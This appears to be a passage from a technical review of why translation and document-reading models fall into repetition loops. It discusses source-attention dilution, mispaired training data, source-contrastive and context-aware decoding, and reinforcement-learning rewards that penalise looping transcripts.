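Removing staticity lowered performance by 28 to 31 points, far more than removing the other features did. Repetition was common in the hallucinations, and the detector that only counts repeated n-grams found 59% of the German-English ones and 71% of the English-Chinese ones. But the results don't show how well staticity identifies loops in particular, because the annotators labelled hallucinations of every kind. The researchers had also deliberately collected bad translations, so hallucinations were far more frequent than in normal use.

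The low-contribution hypothesis has more support in other studies. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022), researchers induced hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word marker into the prefix. They measured contributions with a different method, ALTI+, and found that the model made little use of the source.

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) tested ALTI+ on natural errors. Annotators had judged 323 of its 3,415 German-English translations to be hallucinations. Detection was measured by AUC, the percent chance that a translation with a hallucination looks more suspicious than a translation without one, so 50 is guessing. Low source contribution identified fully detached hallucinations, in which nothing comes from the source, with an AUC of 98.7. For all hallucinations together, including repetitive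 ones, the AUC was 84.9. If the detector were set to catch 90% of all hallucinations, only 12.5% of the translations it flagged would be hallucinations, little better than the 9.5% from flagging everything. Dale and colleagues note that repetitive hallucinations are harder to detect than fully detached ones.

A low source contribution thus seems typical of translations unrelated to the source, but it is a weaker sign of repetition. Xu and colleagues' result may also depend on how they provoked the errors. Disturbing the prefix lowered the source contribution in two studies, while disturbing the source did not.

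Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, seem to contradict the few-tokens hypothesis. They studied a Romanian-English transformer that translated a sentence about a lawsuit against forgers as a repeating "B6 - B6 - B6". They used the network's gradients to measure how much each token contributed, then calculated the entropy of those contributions, which is high when they are spread out. The average entropy over source tokens was 3.91 for hallucinations and 3.51 for correct translations, so the model drew on the source more broadly at each step when it hallucinated.

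Both findings are possible if the distribution is static. A good translation depends on a few source tokens at a time but eventually uses them all. In the three-word example, the static row has an entropy of 1.49 bits at every step and the moving row 0.92, as Tang and colleagues would predict. But averaged over the whole output, the moving row is perfectly even and the static row is not, which matches Xu and colleagues' result.

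### Decoder-only translators

Translation prompts for large language models often contain example translations. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, measured how much each part of the prompt contributed in two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Tower, a version of Llama 2 with further training on translation. In Tower, the prefix contributed more as generation went on, and the source contributed less near the end, much as in Voita and colleagues' encoder-decoder models.

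A low source contribution predicted Tower's hallucinations well, with an AUC of 97.3 for German-English and 88.7 for English-Russian. For Llama 2 on English-Russian, the AUC was 52.3, close to guessing. Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of an example translation from the prompt, while Llama 2's were not. In one of Tower's copies, the source contributed only about a quarter as much as the first example. Zaranis and colleagues didn't test repetition separately, but copying an example resembles a loop in that the model continues text already in its context instead of translating.

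Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied repetition in Llama 2 in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*. With one example in the prompt, the model repeated a string until the end of its output in 0.18% of German-English translations and 1.46% of English-Chinese ones. They first tried to strengthen the model's signal to translate by averaging the outputs of 32 attention heads that were important for translation and adding the result to the model's internal state. On Chinese-English, this raised the repetition rate from 0.35% to about 2% and lowered BLEU by 23%. When the prompt contained no example, the same change reduced the share of outputs in the wrong language by 73%. Strengthening the signal to translate evidently does not ensure that the model uses the source more closely.

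Switching off neurons linked to repetition worked better. The researchers chose neurons that mattered for the second occurrence of a phrase but not the first, and kept only those found in all four translation directions. This reduced repetition by 19% to 39% and changed BLEU by less than 1%. At least part of the repetition therefore depends on a copying mechanism that is not specific to one language pair.

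### How mispaired sentences teach a model to loop

Raunak and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. They added 21,000 mispaired sentences to 160,000 German-English pairs, so that about 12% of the data was wrong. They built these mispaired sentences in four ways and trained a separate model on each version. They then translated 21 test sentences and counted the oscillatory outputs by hand:

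| Mispaired sentences added | German-English | English-German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different target | 0% | 0% |
| 21,000 different sources sharing 21 targets | 4.76% | 0% |
| 21 sources, each repeated 1,000 times with different targets | 76.19% | 47.61% |
| 21 sources, each repeated 1,000 times with the same wrong target | not reported | not reported |

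In the last case, the models memorized the wrong translations and reproduced them perfectly, which leaves little room for loops.

The repeated sources with changing targets produced by far the most loops. Raunak and colleagues suggest that this noise makes the decoder unstable, because it has to produce many outputs from one input. The training objective offers a more specific explanation. For a source $x$ with targets $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(1000)}$, the model minimizes

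$$-\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{1000} \log P\big(y^{(k)} \mid x\big)$$

The targets have nothing in common except that they are sentences in the target language. Unless the model memorizes all of them, the best it can do is ignore the source and predict how likely each sentence is in general, so that $P(y \mid x) \approx P(y)$. For these 21 sources, the translator becomes an open-ended text generator, and beam search then produces repetition, as it did with Riley and Chiang's heavily shortened sources. The 21 sources are complete sentences, but the model has learned in training that they give no information about the target.

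The model's translations of a sentence about pizza production and one about an unpleasant situation both began "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades". This is what one would expect if beam search were searching for the most probable text regardless of the source.

The test set has only 21 sentences, so the rate of 76.19% means 16 outputs and the rate of 4.76% means one. The comparison between noise types is also uneven, because the test sentences were the repeated sources themselves, which the models trained on 21,000 different sources had never seen. The experiment therefore shows what happens to a sentence that was repeatedly mispaired in training, not how often a model trained this way would loop on new text.

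The damage barely spread to the original training sources. When the same models translated all 160,000 of them, the model trained on repeated sources with changing targets produced 24 translations with clearly more repeated four-word phrases than their sources, compared with 17 for the model trained without noise.

### Symptom or cause

A coverage loss penalizes this static pattern. If the attention weights are the same at every step, the loss is at its maximum from the second output token on. Penalizing the pattern would prevent loops only if the pattern causes them, and none of these experiments made a looping model's attention over the source keep changing to see whether the loop stopped.

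The repeated words could also cause the static attention distribution, since attention depends on what the decoder has already written. Or a disturbed source sentence may cause both. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) links hallucination to a deficient encoder, which would fit the last explanation.

Xu and colleagues' fluent hallucinations also had much more static source distributions than good translations, although they didn't repeat themselves. A static source distribution can therefore arise without repetition and doesn't always lead to it. The higher staticity of the repetitive outputs might then come from the repetition itself.

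Tang and colleagues came closest to an intervention. They trained their Romanian-English model further with an added loss that lowers the entropy of the source contributions at each step. They had no reference translations, so they translated the outputs back into Romanian and compared them with the source sentences. On sources that had led to very poor translations, BLEU was 24.46, compared with 10.71 for a model that had continued with ordinary training. However, they did not count loops, and their loss only rewards concentrating on a few tokens at each step, so a model that concentrated on the same token at every step would satisfy it perfectly.

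Xu and colleagues' pairs would allow a more direct test. One could keep the altered source, replace the start of the bad translation with the start of the good one, and measure whether the source distribution begins to move again. If it did, the bad prefix would have been holding the distribution in place, and a coverage model would be treating a symptom.

Neither cure helps much with the sentences that Raunak and colleagues mispaired. Moving the attention along the source doesn't help if no part of the source predicts the output. Source-contrastive decoding, which favours words that are more probable with the true source than with another, can't recover a connection that the model never learned. Raunak and colleagues recommend filtering such pairs out of the training data.

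## Making the output depend more on the source

A more direct way to test whether weak source grounding causes loops is to strengthen the grounding and count the loops that remain. Some methods give source tokens more attention. Others compare the model's predictions given the true source with its predictions given a different source or none, and favour words that the true source makes more probable. Researchers have mostly judged these methods by accuracy, and few have counted repetitions.

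### Why the source loses attention in decoder-only models

A decoder-only model has no attention reserved for the source. It divides the same attention weight between the source and the output, so each new token can reduce the source's share.

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?*, analyse this by treating a decoder-only model as an encoder-decoder model with some unusual features. The "encoder", the part of the computation that processes the source, shares its parameters with the decoder. It also learns to predict the source text, which helps prevent overfitting. But a single attention step covers both the source and the output, which weakens the source's influence on the output.

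They define the sensitivity of the attention result $z_i$ at step $i$ to a source vector $x_j$ as the size of the derivative $\partial z_i / \partial x_j$. For a source of $N$ tokens, and assuming that every token is equally likely to receive attention, they derive upper limits that hold with a probability of at least $1-\delta^2$:

$$\text{encoder-decoder: } C\Big(\frac{1}{N} + \sqrt{\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\Big), \qquad \text{decoder-only: } C\Big(\frac{1}{N+i} + \sqrt{\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\Big)$$

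Only the decoder-only limit falls as the output grows, and the drop is small. With 20 source tokens, 20 output tokens and $\delta = 0.05$, the limits are $1.78\,C$ and $1.76\,C$. An upper limit doesn't determine the actual sensitivity.

Their experiments are more convincing. When they made small random changes to the source vectors, the effect on the attention output shrank with every step in the decoder-only model. They also trained small models from scratch on 13 translation directions. The decoder-only model chose slightly better words than the encoder-decoder model at the start of a translation but worse words later. After about 50 tokens, it also wrote noticeably more words with no basis in the source.

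However, its translations were also slightly too short, averaging 21.45 tokens, compared with 21.85 for the encoder-decoder model and 22.57 for the human references. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model stops early because it receives less and less information about what to write. They did not count loops or report any runaway outputs.

Newer measurements also find that the beginning of the context loses influence as the text grows. In *LaPA²*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied short prefixes that set the tone or topic of a text. If all tokens attracted equal attention on average, a prefix of $l_{\text{pre}}$ tokens in a sequence of $l$ tokens would receive a share of $l_{\text{pre}}/l$. The measured attention closely followed a curve of this kind. In 512-token texts, the first half matched the requested sentiment 92.5% of the time and the second half 74.9%. In 256-token texts,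 the figures were 94.3% and 91.8%.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave models two different prompts followed by the same human-written passage and measured how far apart their internal states remained. After $t$ tokens, the difference had shrunk roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models. Making the passage ten times as long therefore leaves 20% to 28% of the difference that remained after the shorter passage. The difference shrank faster in trained models than in untrained ones. However, the passages were unrelated to the prompts, so the prompts were of little use in predicting them. A translation model needs its source for nearly every word, so the source's influence may fade more slowly.

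The source can also lose influence for reasons other than competition for attention. Voita and colleagues found that the source's contribution falls during a translation even in encoder-decoder models. Zaranis and colleagues found that, in large language models, the contribution of the translation generated so far grew much more steeply from English into German than from German into English, although the architecture was the same.

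The effect of dilution on loops depends mostly on the length of the output. A translation is usually about as long as its source, so attention spread evenly over both would still give the source half the weight at the end. Dilution alone is therefore unlikely to start a loop in the translation of a single sentence. But if a model has looped for 980 tokens after a 20-token source, evenly spread attention would give the source only 2% of the weight, which may make the loop harder to leave.

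### Giving the source more attention

Fu and colleagues add an attention layer that covers only the source positions. As in cross-attention, the source then has its own attention weights, which don't compete with those on the output generated so far. Average BLEU rose from 30.45 to 31.57. With a few other changes, the model reached 31.91, about the same as the encoder-decoder model's 31.86, with a quarter fewer parameters. Translations also became longer. The extra layer requires training, so it can't simply be added to an existing model.

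Yang and colleagues' method needs no training. It adds $\alpha \log(l/l_{\text{pre}})$ to the attention score of every prefix token, which multiplies the token's weight before normalization by $(l/l_{\text{pre}})^\alpha$. With a 100-token source, 900 tokens of output and otherwise even attention, this would raise the source's share of attention from 10% to 26% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and to 53% at $\alpha = 1$. The method improved control over tone and topic in long texts.

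More attention to the prompt can cause repetition. Xiang tested a similar bias that grows with the logarithm of the output length. It helped models follow instructions and raised perplexity slightly, but it also made them echo the instruction in their output. This fits what is known about copying heads, since a model that attends more to a piece of text is more likely to copy it. In conversations with several turns, a constant increase in attention worked as well as the growing one, so the benefit seems to come from the additional attention and not from an exact correction for dilution.

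### Source-contrastive decoding

In *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023) change how the decoder scores words without changing the attention. They reason that a translation unrelated to its source should be about as probable given any other source. Their method runs the model on the true source $x$ and on a random sentence $x'$ from the same document, with the same translation so far, and penalizes words that are probable in both cases.

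The simplest way to do this is to score each candidate token $y$ as

$$\log P(y \mid x, \text{prefix}) - \lambda \log P(y \mid x', \text{prefix})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the contrast. Suppose that the decoder is in a loop. The next token of the loop has a probability of 0.9 whichever source the model receives, because the model predicts it from the repeated text. The correct token has a probability of 0.05 with the true source and 0.001 with the random one:

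| Token | True source | Random source | Score at $\lambda = 0$ | Score at $\lambda = 0.1$ | Score at $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | 0.9 | 0.9 | -0.11 | -0.09 | -0.05 |
| Correct | 0.05 | 0.001 | -3.00 | -2.30 | 0.46 |

A weak contrast leaves the loop in place, and the correct token wins once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.42.

Sennrich and colleagues' published formula is different. It subtracts the probabilities before taking the logarithm:

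$$\log\big(P(y \mid x, \text{prefix}) - \lambda\, P(y \mid x', \text{prefix})\big)$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.7. In the example, the looping token then scores $0.9 - 0.63 = 0.27$ and the correct token 0.049, so the loop continues. The correct token would score higher only with a $\lambda$ above about 0.95. More generally, at $\lambda = 0.7$, a token that is equally probable with both sources keeps 30% of its probability as its score. If that probability is above 0.77, the other tokens together have less than 0.23, so none of them can score higher.

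This formula should therefore be better at preventing loops than at breaking them, because the first copies of a phrase are usually less probable than later ones. Beam search helps somewhat because it compares whole translations, and a long loop accumulates a penalty of $\log 0.3 = -1.2$ for every token that is equally probable with both sources. But beam search can only switch to a better translation if it has kept one among its candidates.

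### What source contrast did to loops and quality

Sennrich and colleagues tested two multilingual encoder-decoder models: M2M-100, with 418 million parameters, and SMaLL-100, which its developers trained to imitate a much larger version of M2M-100. About half of the 57 translation directions they tested were between Afrikaans, Asturian, Croatian, Pashto, Urdu and Zulu, most of which have little training data. Most of the others were between non-English languages, such as Czech and Slovak or Hindi and Bengali, and four were between English and German or French.

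They counted an output as an oscillatory hallucination if the count of its most frequent four-word sequence exceeded that of the most frequent one in the source by two or more. The table gives the percentage of such outputs without and with source contrast:

| Translation directions | M2M-100 | SMaLL-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Between the six languages above | 16.9 → 3.7 | 11.2 → 3.9 |
| Other directions without English | 2.4 → 0.3 | 0.7 → 0.1 |
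| English with German or French | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| All | 9.3 → 2.0 | 5.9 → 2.0 |

Source contrast removed 78% of M2M-100's oscillatory hallucinations and 66% of SMaLL-100's. This is the best evidence that stronger source grounding reduces loops in text. But one output in 50 still repeated itself, and the researchers did not report how long the repetitions were.

The paper's main reductions, 92% and 75%, also depend on a second contrast. It keeps the true source but sets the target to a wrong language, such as English, and penalizes words that are also probable in that translation. With both contrasts, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.5%.

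Average quality improved on the main measure, chrF2, which compares sequences of characters with a human reference. Over all directions it rose from 39.0 to 40.3 for M2M-100 and from 41.4 to 42.5 for SMaLL-100. The largest gains came where the models had been worst. For example, SMaLL-100's score from Urdu into Zulu rose from 11.6 to 19.5. Between English and German or French, where there were no oscillatory hallucinations to remove, quality fell slightly, from 61.3 to 60.8 and from 62.5 to 62.1. The researchers had tuned $\lambda$ only on Pashto to Asturian, and a weaker contrast might have done less harm to good translations.

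Source contrast also made M2M-100 produce English more often when another language was required, in 375 of 57,684 outputs compared with 260 without it. This is probably because an English translation depends on the true source as much as a correct translation does, so the contrast favours both.

The choice of random sentence hardly mattered, and using three instead of one raised chrF2 by only 0.1. Sennrich and colleagues also tried Llama 2, a decoder-only model, but they used only the language contrast and didn't count repetitions. Their results therefore don't show whether source contrast works in decoder-only models, where attention is split between the source and the output.

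### Context-aware decoding and classifier-free guidance

Two related methods compare the true source with no source at all. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding for language models that ignore a document in the prompt. One model, for example, received a text stating that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and still answered that it had won twice. With $c$ for the document and $q$ for the question or instruction, the method scores each token as

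$$(1+\alpha)\log P(y \mid c, q, \text{prefix}) - \alpha \log P(y \mid q, \text{prefix})$$

Classifier-free guidance, which comes from image generation, uses almost the same formula. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to language models:

$$\log P(y \mid \text{prefix}) + \gamma\big(\log P(y \mid c, \text{prefix}) - \log P(y \mid \text{prefix})\big)$$

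Here $c$ is the prompt, and $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary decoding. Setting $\gamma = 1 + \alpha$ makes the formulas the same, apart from which part of the prompt the comparison leaves out. Dividing either by $\gamma$ doesn't change which token has the highest score, and it gives the earlier logarithmic score with $\lambda = (\gamma-1)/\gamma$. We can therefore check which settings would break the loop in the example, assuming that removing the source has the same effect as replacing it:

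| Use | Setting | Equivalent $\lambda$ | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance in translation | $\gamma$ = 1.1 to 1.25 | 0.09 to 0.20 | Looping token |
| Context-aware summarization | $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 0.33 | Looping token |
| Context-aware decoding when the document contradicts what the model has learned | $\alpha$ = 1 | 0.50 | Correct token |

The settings that researchers chose for translation and summarization are therefore too weak to break a loop this strong, but they could still prevent some loops from starting.

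Neither study measured repetition. In Shi and colleagues' tests, context-aware decoding raised a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model's ROUGE-L score on news summaries from 25.8 to 31.8 and a measure of factual accuracy from 76.8 to 87.8. For the summaries they used nucleus sampling, which already reduces loops, so the gains are weak evidence about repetition.

Sanchez and colleagues found that a little guidance helped in French-English translation and more was harmful. With no example in the prompt, a 3-billion-parameter Bloom model scored 14.16 BLEU at $\gamma = 1$, 15.81 at 1.1 and 14.16 again at 1.25. With one example translation, BLEU fell from 29.84 to 28.53 at $\gamma = 1.1$. Guidance also concentrated probability on fewer words, lowering the average entropy of the predictions from 5.4 to 4.7. Lowering the temperature also concentrates probability, and it makes sampling more like greedy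 decoding, which loops more.

Their sample texts suggest how guidance might increase repetition. Given a prompt about a dragon flying over Paris, GPT-2 Medium with $\gamma = 1.5$ stayed on topic but wrote "the dragon was born" four times within a few paragraphs. Without guidance, it drifted to Nazi Germany and mentioned "the German Reich" three times. One pair of texts isn't enough to tell which setting repeats more.

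### Contrast can reduce repetition without a better use of the source

Better evidence comes from image generation, where some models produce a picture as a sequence of tokens. In *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) filled the first fifth of an image with copies of one randomly chosen token and let three models continue with greedy decoding. A text prompt did not weaken the repetition. The models repeated the token in 55%, 75% and 73% of the remaining positions with a prompt, and in 52%, 75% and 68% without one.

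With greedy decoding, these models produced pictures of almost a single colour. Guidance restored normal pictures because it subtracts what the predictions with and without the prompt have in common, which is mostly a tendency to repeat. Using only the difference between the two predictions produced overly complicated textures. Zhou and colleagues also proved, for a transformer with one attention layer, that the tendency to repeat can come from the training images, which consist largely of plain background, so even a well-trained model can favour repetition.

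Contrasting two models can reduce repetition even when there is no source. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) subtracts a smaller language model's log probabilities from a larger one's on open-ended text. The large model alone gave repetitive text a much higher average log probability per token (-0.79) than human text (-3.20). After the subtraction, human text scored higher, at 0.62 compared with 0.21 for repetitive text. Both models tend to repeat, and the subtraction largely removes that tendency.

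This makes Sennrich and colleagues' result harder to interpret. The model's predictions for a random source also reflect its tendency to repeat, so subtracting them could reduce loops even if the model used the true source no better than before. Comparing source contrast with contrast against a smaller model on the same translations would help separate the effects.

### Where contrast fails

A loop copied from the source can receive a good score. The summarizer of See and colleagues, before they added coverage, copied the same accurate sentence three times. Suppose such a model has just finished the sentence. The token that would restart it has probability 0.5 with the article and 0.02 without it, and the token that would begin a new sentence from the article has probability 0.3 with the article and 0.02 without it. Under ordinary decoding, the repetition is 1.7 times as likely as the new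 sentence. Context-aware decoding with $\alpha = 1$ squares that ratio to 2.8, because both tokens are equally improbable without the article.

Once the sentence has appeared several times, the model can predict the next copy from its own output, so the copy's probability without the article rises and the contrast begins to penalize the repetition. Contrast would therefore be least useful at the second copy, when the loop would be easiest to prevent. None of these studies tested this case.

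Contrast also works only if the source affects the model's predictions. If the predictions are the same with and without the true source, subtracting one from the other with any weight $\lambda$ below 1 leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. Contrast therefore can't help with Raunak and colleagues' mispaired sentences, and any remedy has to come from training. *Contrastive Token Learning with Similarity Decay for Repetition Suppression in Machine Translation* (2024) proposes a training method for both dedicated translation models and large language models, and reports that it prevents oscillatory hallucinations. But the method is meant to suppress repeated tokens, not to strengthen the link to the source, so the results don't test source grounding.

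A strong contrast can also promote nonsense. At $\alpha = 1$, context-aware decoding ranks tokens by the square of their probability with the source, divided by their probability without it. In the earlier example, the looping token scores 0.9 and the correct one 2.5. A token with a probability of 0.001 with the source and 0.0000001 without it scores 10 and ranks above both, although it is very unlikely even with the source. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore excludes tokens that are improbable given the prompt. This safeguard can let a loop continue by excluding the correct token too. If the cutoff were a tenth of the top token's probability, it would be 0.09 in the example, and the correct token has a probability of only 0.05.

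Some newer versions reduce the contrast when it seems unnecessary. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) warns that too much contrast disrupts generation when the predictions with and without the context already agree. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) measures how much the context changes the prediction at each step and treats confident agreement as a sign that no correction is needed. This is sensible for answering questions, but in a strong loop the model also confidently predicts the next copy with or without the source, so a method of this kind would probably not interrupt the loop.

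The extra computation is a further limit. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that context-aware decoding doubles computation because it needs two passes through the network. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) gives a more detailed count, in which the second pass leaves out the document. For a 1,000-token article, a 20-token instruction and a 100-token summary, the two passes process 1,240 tokens, 11% more than the 1,120 in a single pass. However, most systems store earlier computations and process only the newest token at each step, so writing the summary still takes about twice the computation.

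## Repetition in text and speech recognition

Text and speech recognition leave a model very little freedom. A legible page has one correct transcript, apart from formatting choices, whereas a sentence can be translated in many acceptable ways. If a model loops while transcribing such a page, the task's open-endedness can't explain the loop, because the input contains almost the whole answer.

Most current document-reading models are vision-language models. An image encoder turns the page into a sequence of image tokens, and a decoder-only language model continues that sequence with the text, so the image competes with the growing transcript for attention. Whisper has an encoder-decoder design with separate cross-attention to the audio, but models of both kinds get stuck in repetition loops.

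A model can loop because it makes too little use of an informative source, such as a clean page of print, or because the source contains too little information. A blank page or a silent recording contains nothing to transcribe, so the decoder should output only the end-of-text marker. More attention to such a source helps only if the model has learned in training to return an empty transcript for it.

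### Loop rates in document reading

Specialized models loop on roughly 0.5% to 4% of pages in the languages and layouts they were built for, and on many more in others. Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin (2026), in *LightOnOCR*, tested a one-billion-parameter model on the 1,403 PDF pages of OlmOCR-Bench and transcribed each page three times. Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues (2026), in *Typhoon OCR 2*, used MDPBench, which has 320 English and Thai pages, 240 of them photographs. Cardoso and colleagues tested many open models on 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese. Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition*, used 2,465 images of single handwritten lines.

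| Model | Test | Criterion for a loop | Loop rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightOnOCR-2, before and after reinforcement learning | OlmOCR-Bench | Text compresses to under 13% of its size | 1.14 → 0.50 |
| Typhoon OCR 2 (2 billion parameters), before and after reinforcement learning | MDPBench | One line fills over half the output, a phrase occurs 15 times in a row, or a long text compresses to under 8% | 3.2 → 0.7 |
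| olmOCR-2-7B | Portuguese pages | Repeated n-grams, and output reaches the length limit | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Portuguese pages | Same | 5.65 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | Portuguese pages | Same | 21.98 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Urdu lines | One to four words occur three times in a row | 1.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Urdu lines | Same | 0.81 |

The criteria differ too much to rank results across tests. Qwen3-VL-8B looped seven times as often on Portuguese pages as on Urdu lines, but a loop has far more places to start in a whole page, and the Urdu test capped every output at 128 tokens.

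In a second experiment, Yaqoob and colleagues gave each model the line image and a poor transcript from Tesseract, an older text recognizer, and asked for a correction. Loops occurred in 3.37% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's outputs and 1.42% of Qwen3-VL-8B's, and in none from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite or Claude Sonnet 5. The Qwen rates are about twice those without the transcript, possibly because the garbled text gave the models more to copy. But the detector had also changed to count phrases of two to four words that occurred three times anywhere in the line, in a row or not, so the increase may not be real.

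A larger sample comes from the company Reflection, which converted PDFs to text to train its language model Beam. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a loop detector with 89.5% precision and 92.0% recall that wrongly flags 0.06% of clean pages. If every page without a loop counts as clean, these figures imply that about 0.55% of pages, or one in 180, had loops.

Comparable repetition rates for translation by large language models come from a 2024 study by Wang, Li and colleagues of Llama 2, an older model. These rates are roughly in the range of the better document readers, but they are weak evidence about current translation models.

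### Pages that trigger loops

Reflection found that its text-recognition model looped mainly on blank, degraded or content-rich pages. These pages pose different problems, because a blank page has no text to transcribe, a degraded page has text the encoder may not be able to extract, and a content-rich page has more text than most.

LightOnOCR-2 addresses blank pages in its training data, which pairs them with an empty transcript. Some of the automatic transcripts for these pages originally contained messages such as "this page is empty", which the researchers removed. Reflection examines the image to find and remove blank pages, because its model sometimes writes text for a page that has none.

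Rows of dots, as in a form or a table of contents, can also cause loops. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) reports that several vision-language models transcribed pages of historical Uruguayan documents correctly until they reached a long run of dots, then fell into a loop. Here the correct transcript is itself repetitive, so the model has to copy the same symbol many times and then stop, but the last dot it wrote doesn't indicate how many remain. A record of the image positions already used could help if attention moved along the row.

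Numbered lists and tables can produce loops that never repeat exactly, so a rule that looks only for identical phrases would miss a list that counts to 5,000. Reflection's detector checks for runaway counting, an implausibly long series of increasing numbers. It also masks digits before searching for repeated strings, and measures compression over the end of the text as well as the whole.

Illegible text doesn't always make a model repeat itself. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to transcribe five of the Urdu lines, all hard to read even for a fluent reader. InternVL3.5-8B instead wrote fluent Urdu unrelated to the image. Its character error rate was 106%, worse than the 100% an empty transcript would get. A model can therefore ignore the source almost completely without repeating itself.

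### Data variety, structural tokens and training order

Pages unlike the training data also trigger loops. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* by training a document reader, DocHumming, with three changes and then removing one at a time.

The first change was to train on more varied data. The researchers placed tables, formulas and paragraphs into 576,000 page layouts to make about three million artificial pages, and distorted a fifth of them to look like photographs. For comparison, they also trained on an equally large set converted from LaTeX documents, which have a narrow range of layouts.

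They also gave structural tokens, such as the tags that open and close table cells, four times the weight of other tokens in the training loss. If 20 of 100 tokens in a table are tags, this raises their share of the total weight from 20% to 50%. A wrong tag may do unusual damage because the model faces the same choice after every cell, between another cell, a new row and the end of the table. If it loses its place, starting another row always looks plausible, much as starting over did for the reasoning models at a fork.

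Finally, the researchers trained in two stages, first on isolated elements such as single tables and then on whole pages. The test pages came from OmniDocBench, a collection of printed documents, and from photographs of the same pages, either printed and crumpled or displayed on a screen. They counted an output as a loop if a structured pattern occurred more than ten times and the text reached the length limit.

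| Training | Printed: score | Printed: loops (%) | Photographed: score | Photographed: loops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 93.75 | 2.1 | 87.03 | 4.3 |
| Without varied layouts | 89.96 | 4.7 | 78.82 | 8.6 |
| Without extra weight on structure | 88.74 | 4.6 | 84.90 | 5.4 |
| Without the two stages | 91.24 | 4.2 | 85.39 | 4.9 |

Removing any one change doubled the loop rate on printed pages. On photographs, only the varied layouts made a large difference, which supports the idea that unfamiliar pages cause loops. The researchers report one result per condition, so the smaller differences may be noise.

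The amount of data mattered too. When the second stage used only artificial pages, the loop rate on printed pages fell from 7.9% with one million pages to 3.8% with three million, but only to 3.7% with four million. Li and colleagues attribute the plateau to their fixed stock of elements and layouts, which additional pages mostly recombine. Training on 100,000 hand-annotated real pages produced fewer loops (5.4%) than training on a million artificial ones.

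Adapting a model to new documents can also make it loop more often. Nonesung and colleagues fine-tuned an existing text-recognition model on Thai documents. Its score on Thai pages rose by 16.8 points, but the number of looping pages in the 320-page test also rose, from 3.0 to 10.3, averaged over four runs.

### Reinforcement learning against loops

Ordinary training never exposes a model to its own copying errors. Reinforcement learning scores whole transcripts that the model generates, so a repetition loop can directly lower the score.

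LightOnOCR-2 and Typhoon OCR 2 were trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several transcripts of the same page, 28 in LightOnOCR-2 and 8 in Typhoon. A program scores each one, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

Taghadouini and colleagues reward a transcript mainly for the share of small tests it passes, such as whether a given sentence is present. They added a penalty for text that compresses too well and a check that the transcript ends properly. The loop rate fell from 1.14% to 0.50%, and the overall benchmark score rose from 81.8 to 83.2, but the score on old scans fell from 47.0 to 42.2. The reward also changed in several other ways, including tests of mathematical formatting, so the penalty may not explain the whole reduction in loops.

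Typhoon's reward for a transcript $\hat{y}$ with reference $y$ is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{y} \text{ reaches the length limit without ending} \\ m(\hat{y}, y)\cdot \max(0.6,\; 1 - 0.1\,k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $m$ is an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and $k$ is the number of kinds of structural error in the transcript, one of which is heavy repetition. A transcript with an accuracy of 0.9 and one kind of error receives 0.81. A transcript that reads the whole page correctly and then loops to the limit receives nothing.

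This reward works only if some of the sampled transcripts loop, and loops are rarer at higher temperatures. In a pilot with 160 prompts, 13.1% of outputs reached the limit with greedy decoding, 5.3% at a temperature of 0.8 and 1.4% at 1.0. Early training runs at 1.0 did not reduce loops in greedy decoding, probably because the model saw too few of them, although other settings also differed, so the researchers sampled at 0.8. They also trained only a small set of added weights, because a run that updated the whole language model became unstable and looped on 35 pages, compared with 5.

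After GRPO, the average number of pages on which the larger Typhoon model looped fell from 10.3 to 2.3, slightly below its level before the Thai training. For the smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter model, it fell only from 12.8 to 8.5.

GRPO also reduced errors other than loops. About 14 pages that had failed before GRPO were readable afterwards, and they account for 84% of the larger model's reduction in text error. Fewer than half of them had looped. On one Thai textbook page, the model before GRPO had stopped after writing only the page number. A reward that penalized only long outputs could have encouraged this error, but $m$ compares the transcript with the full reference, so it also penalizes stopping early.

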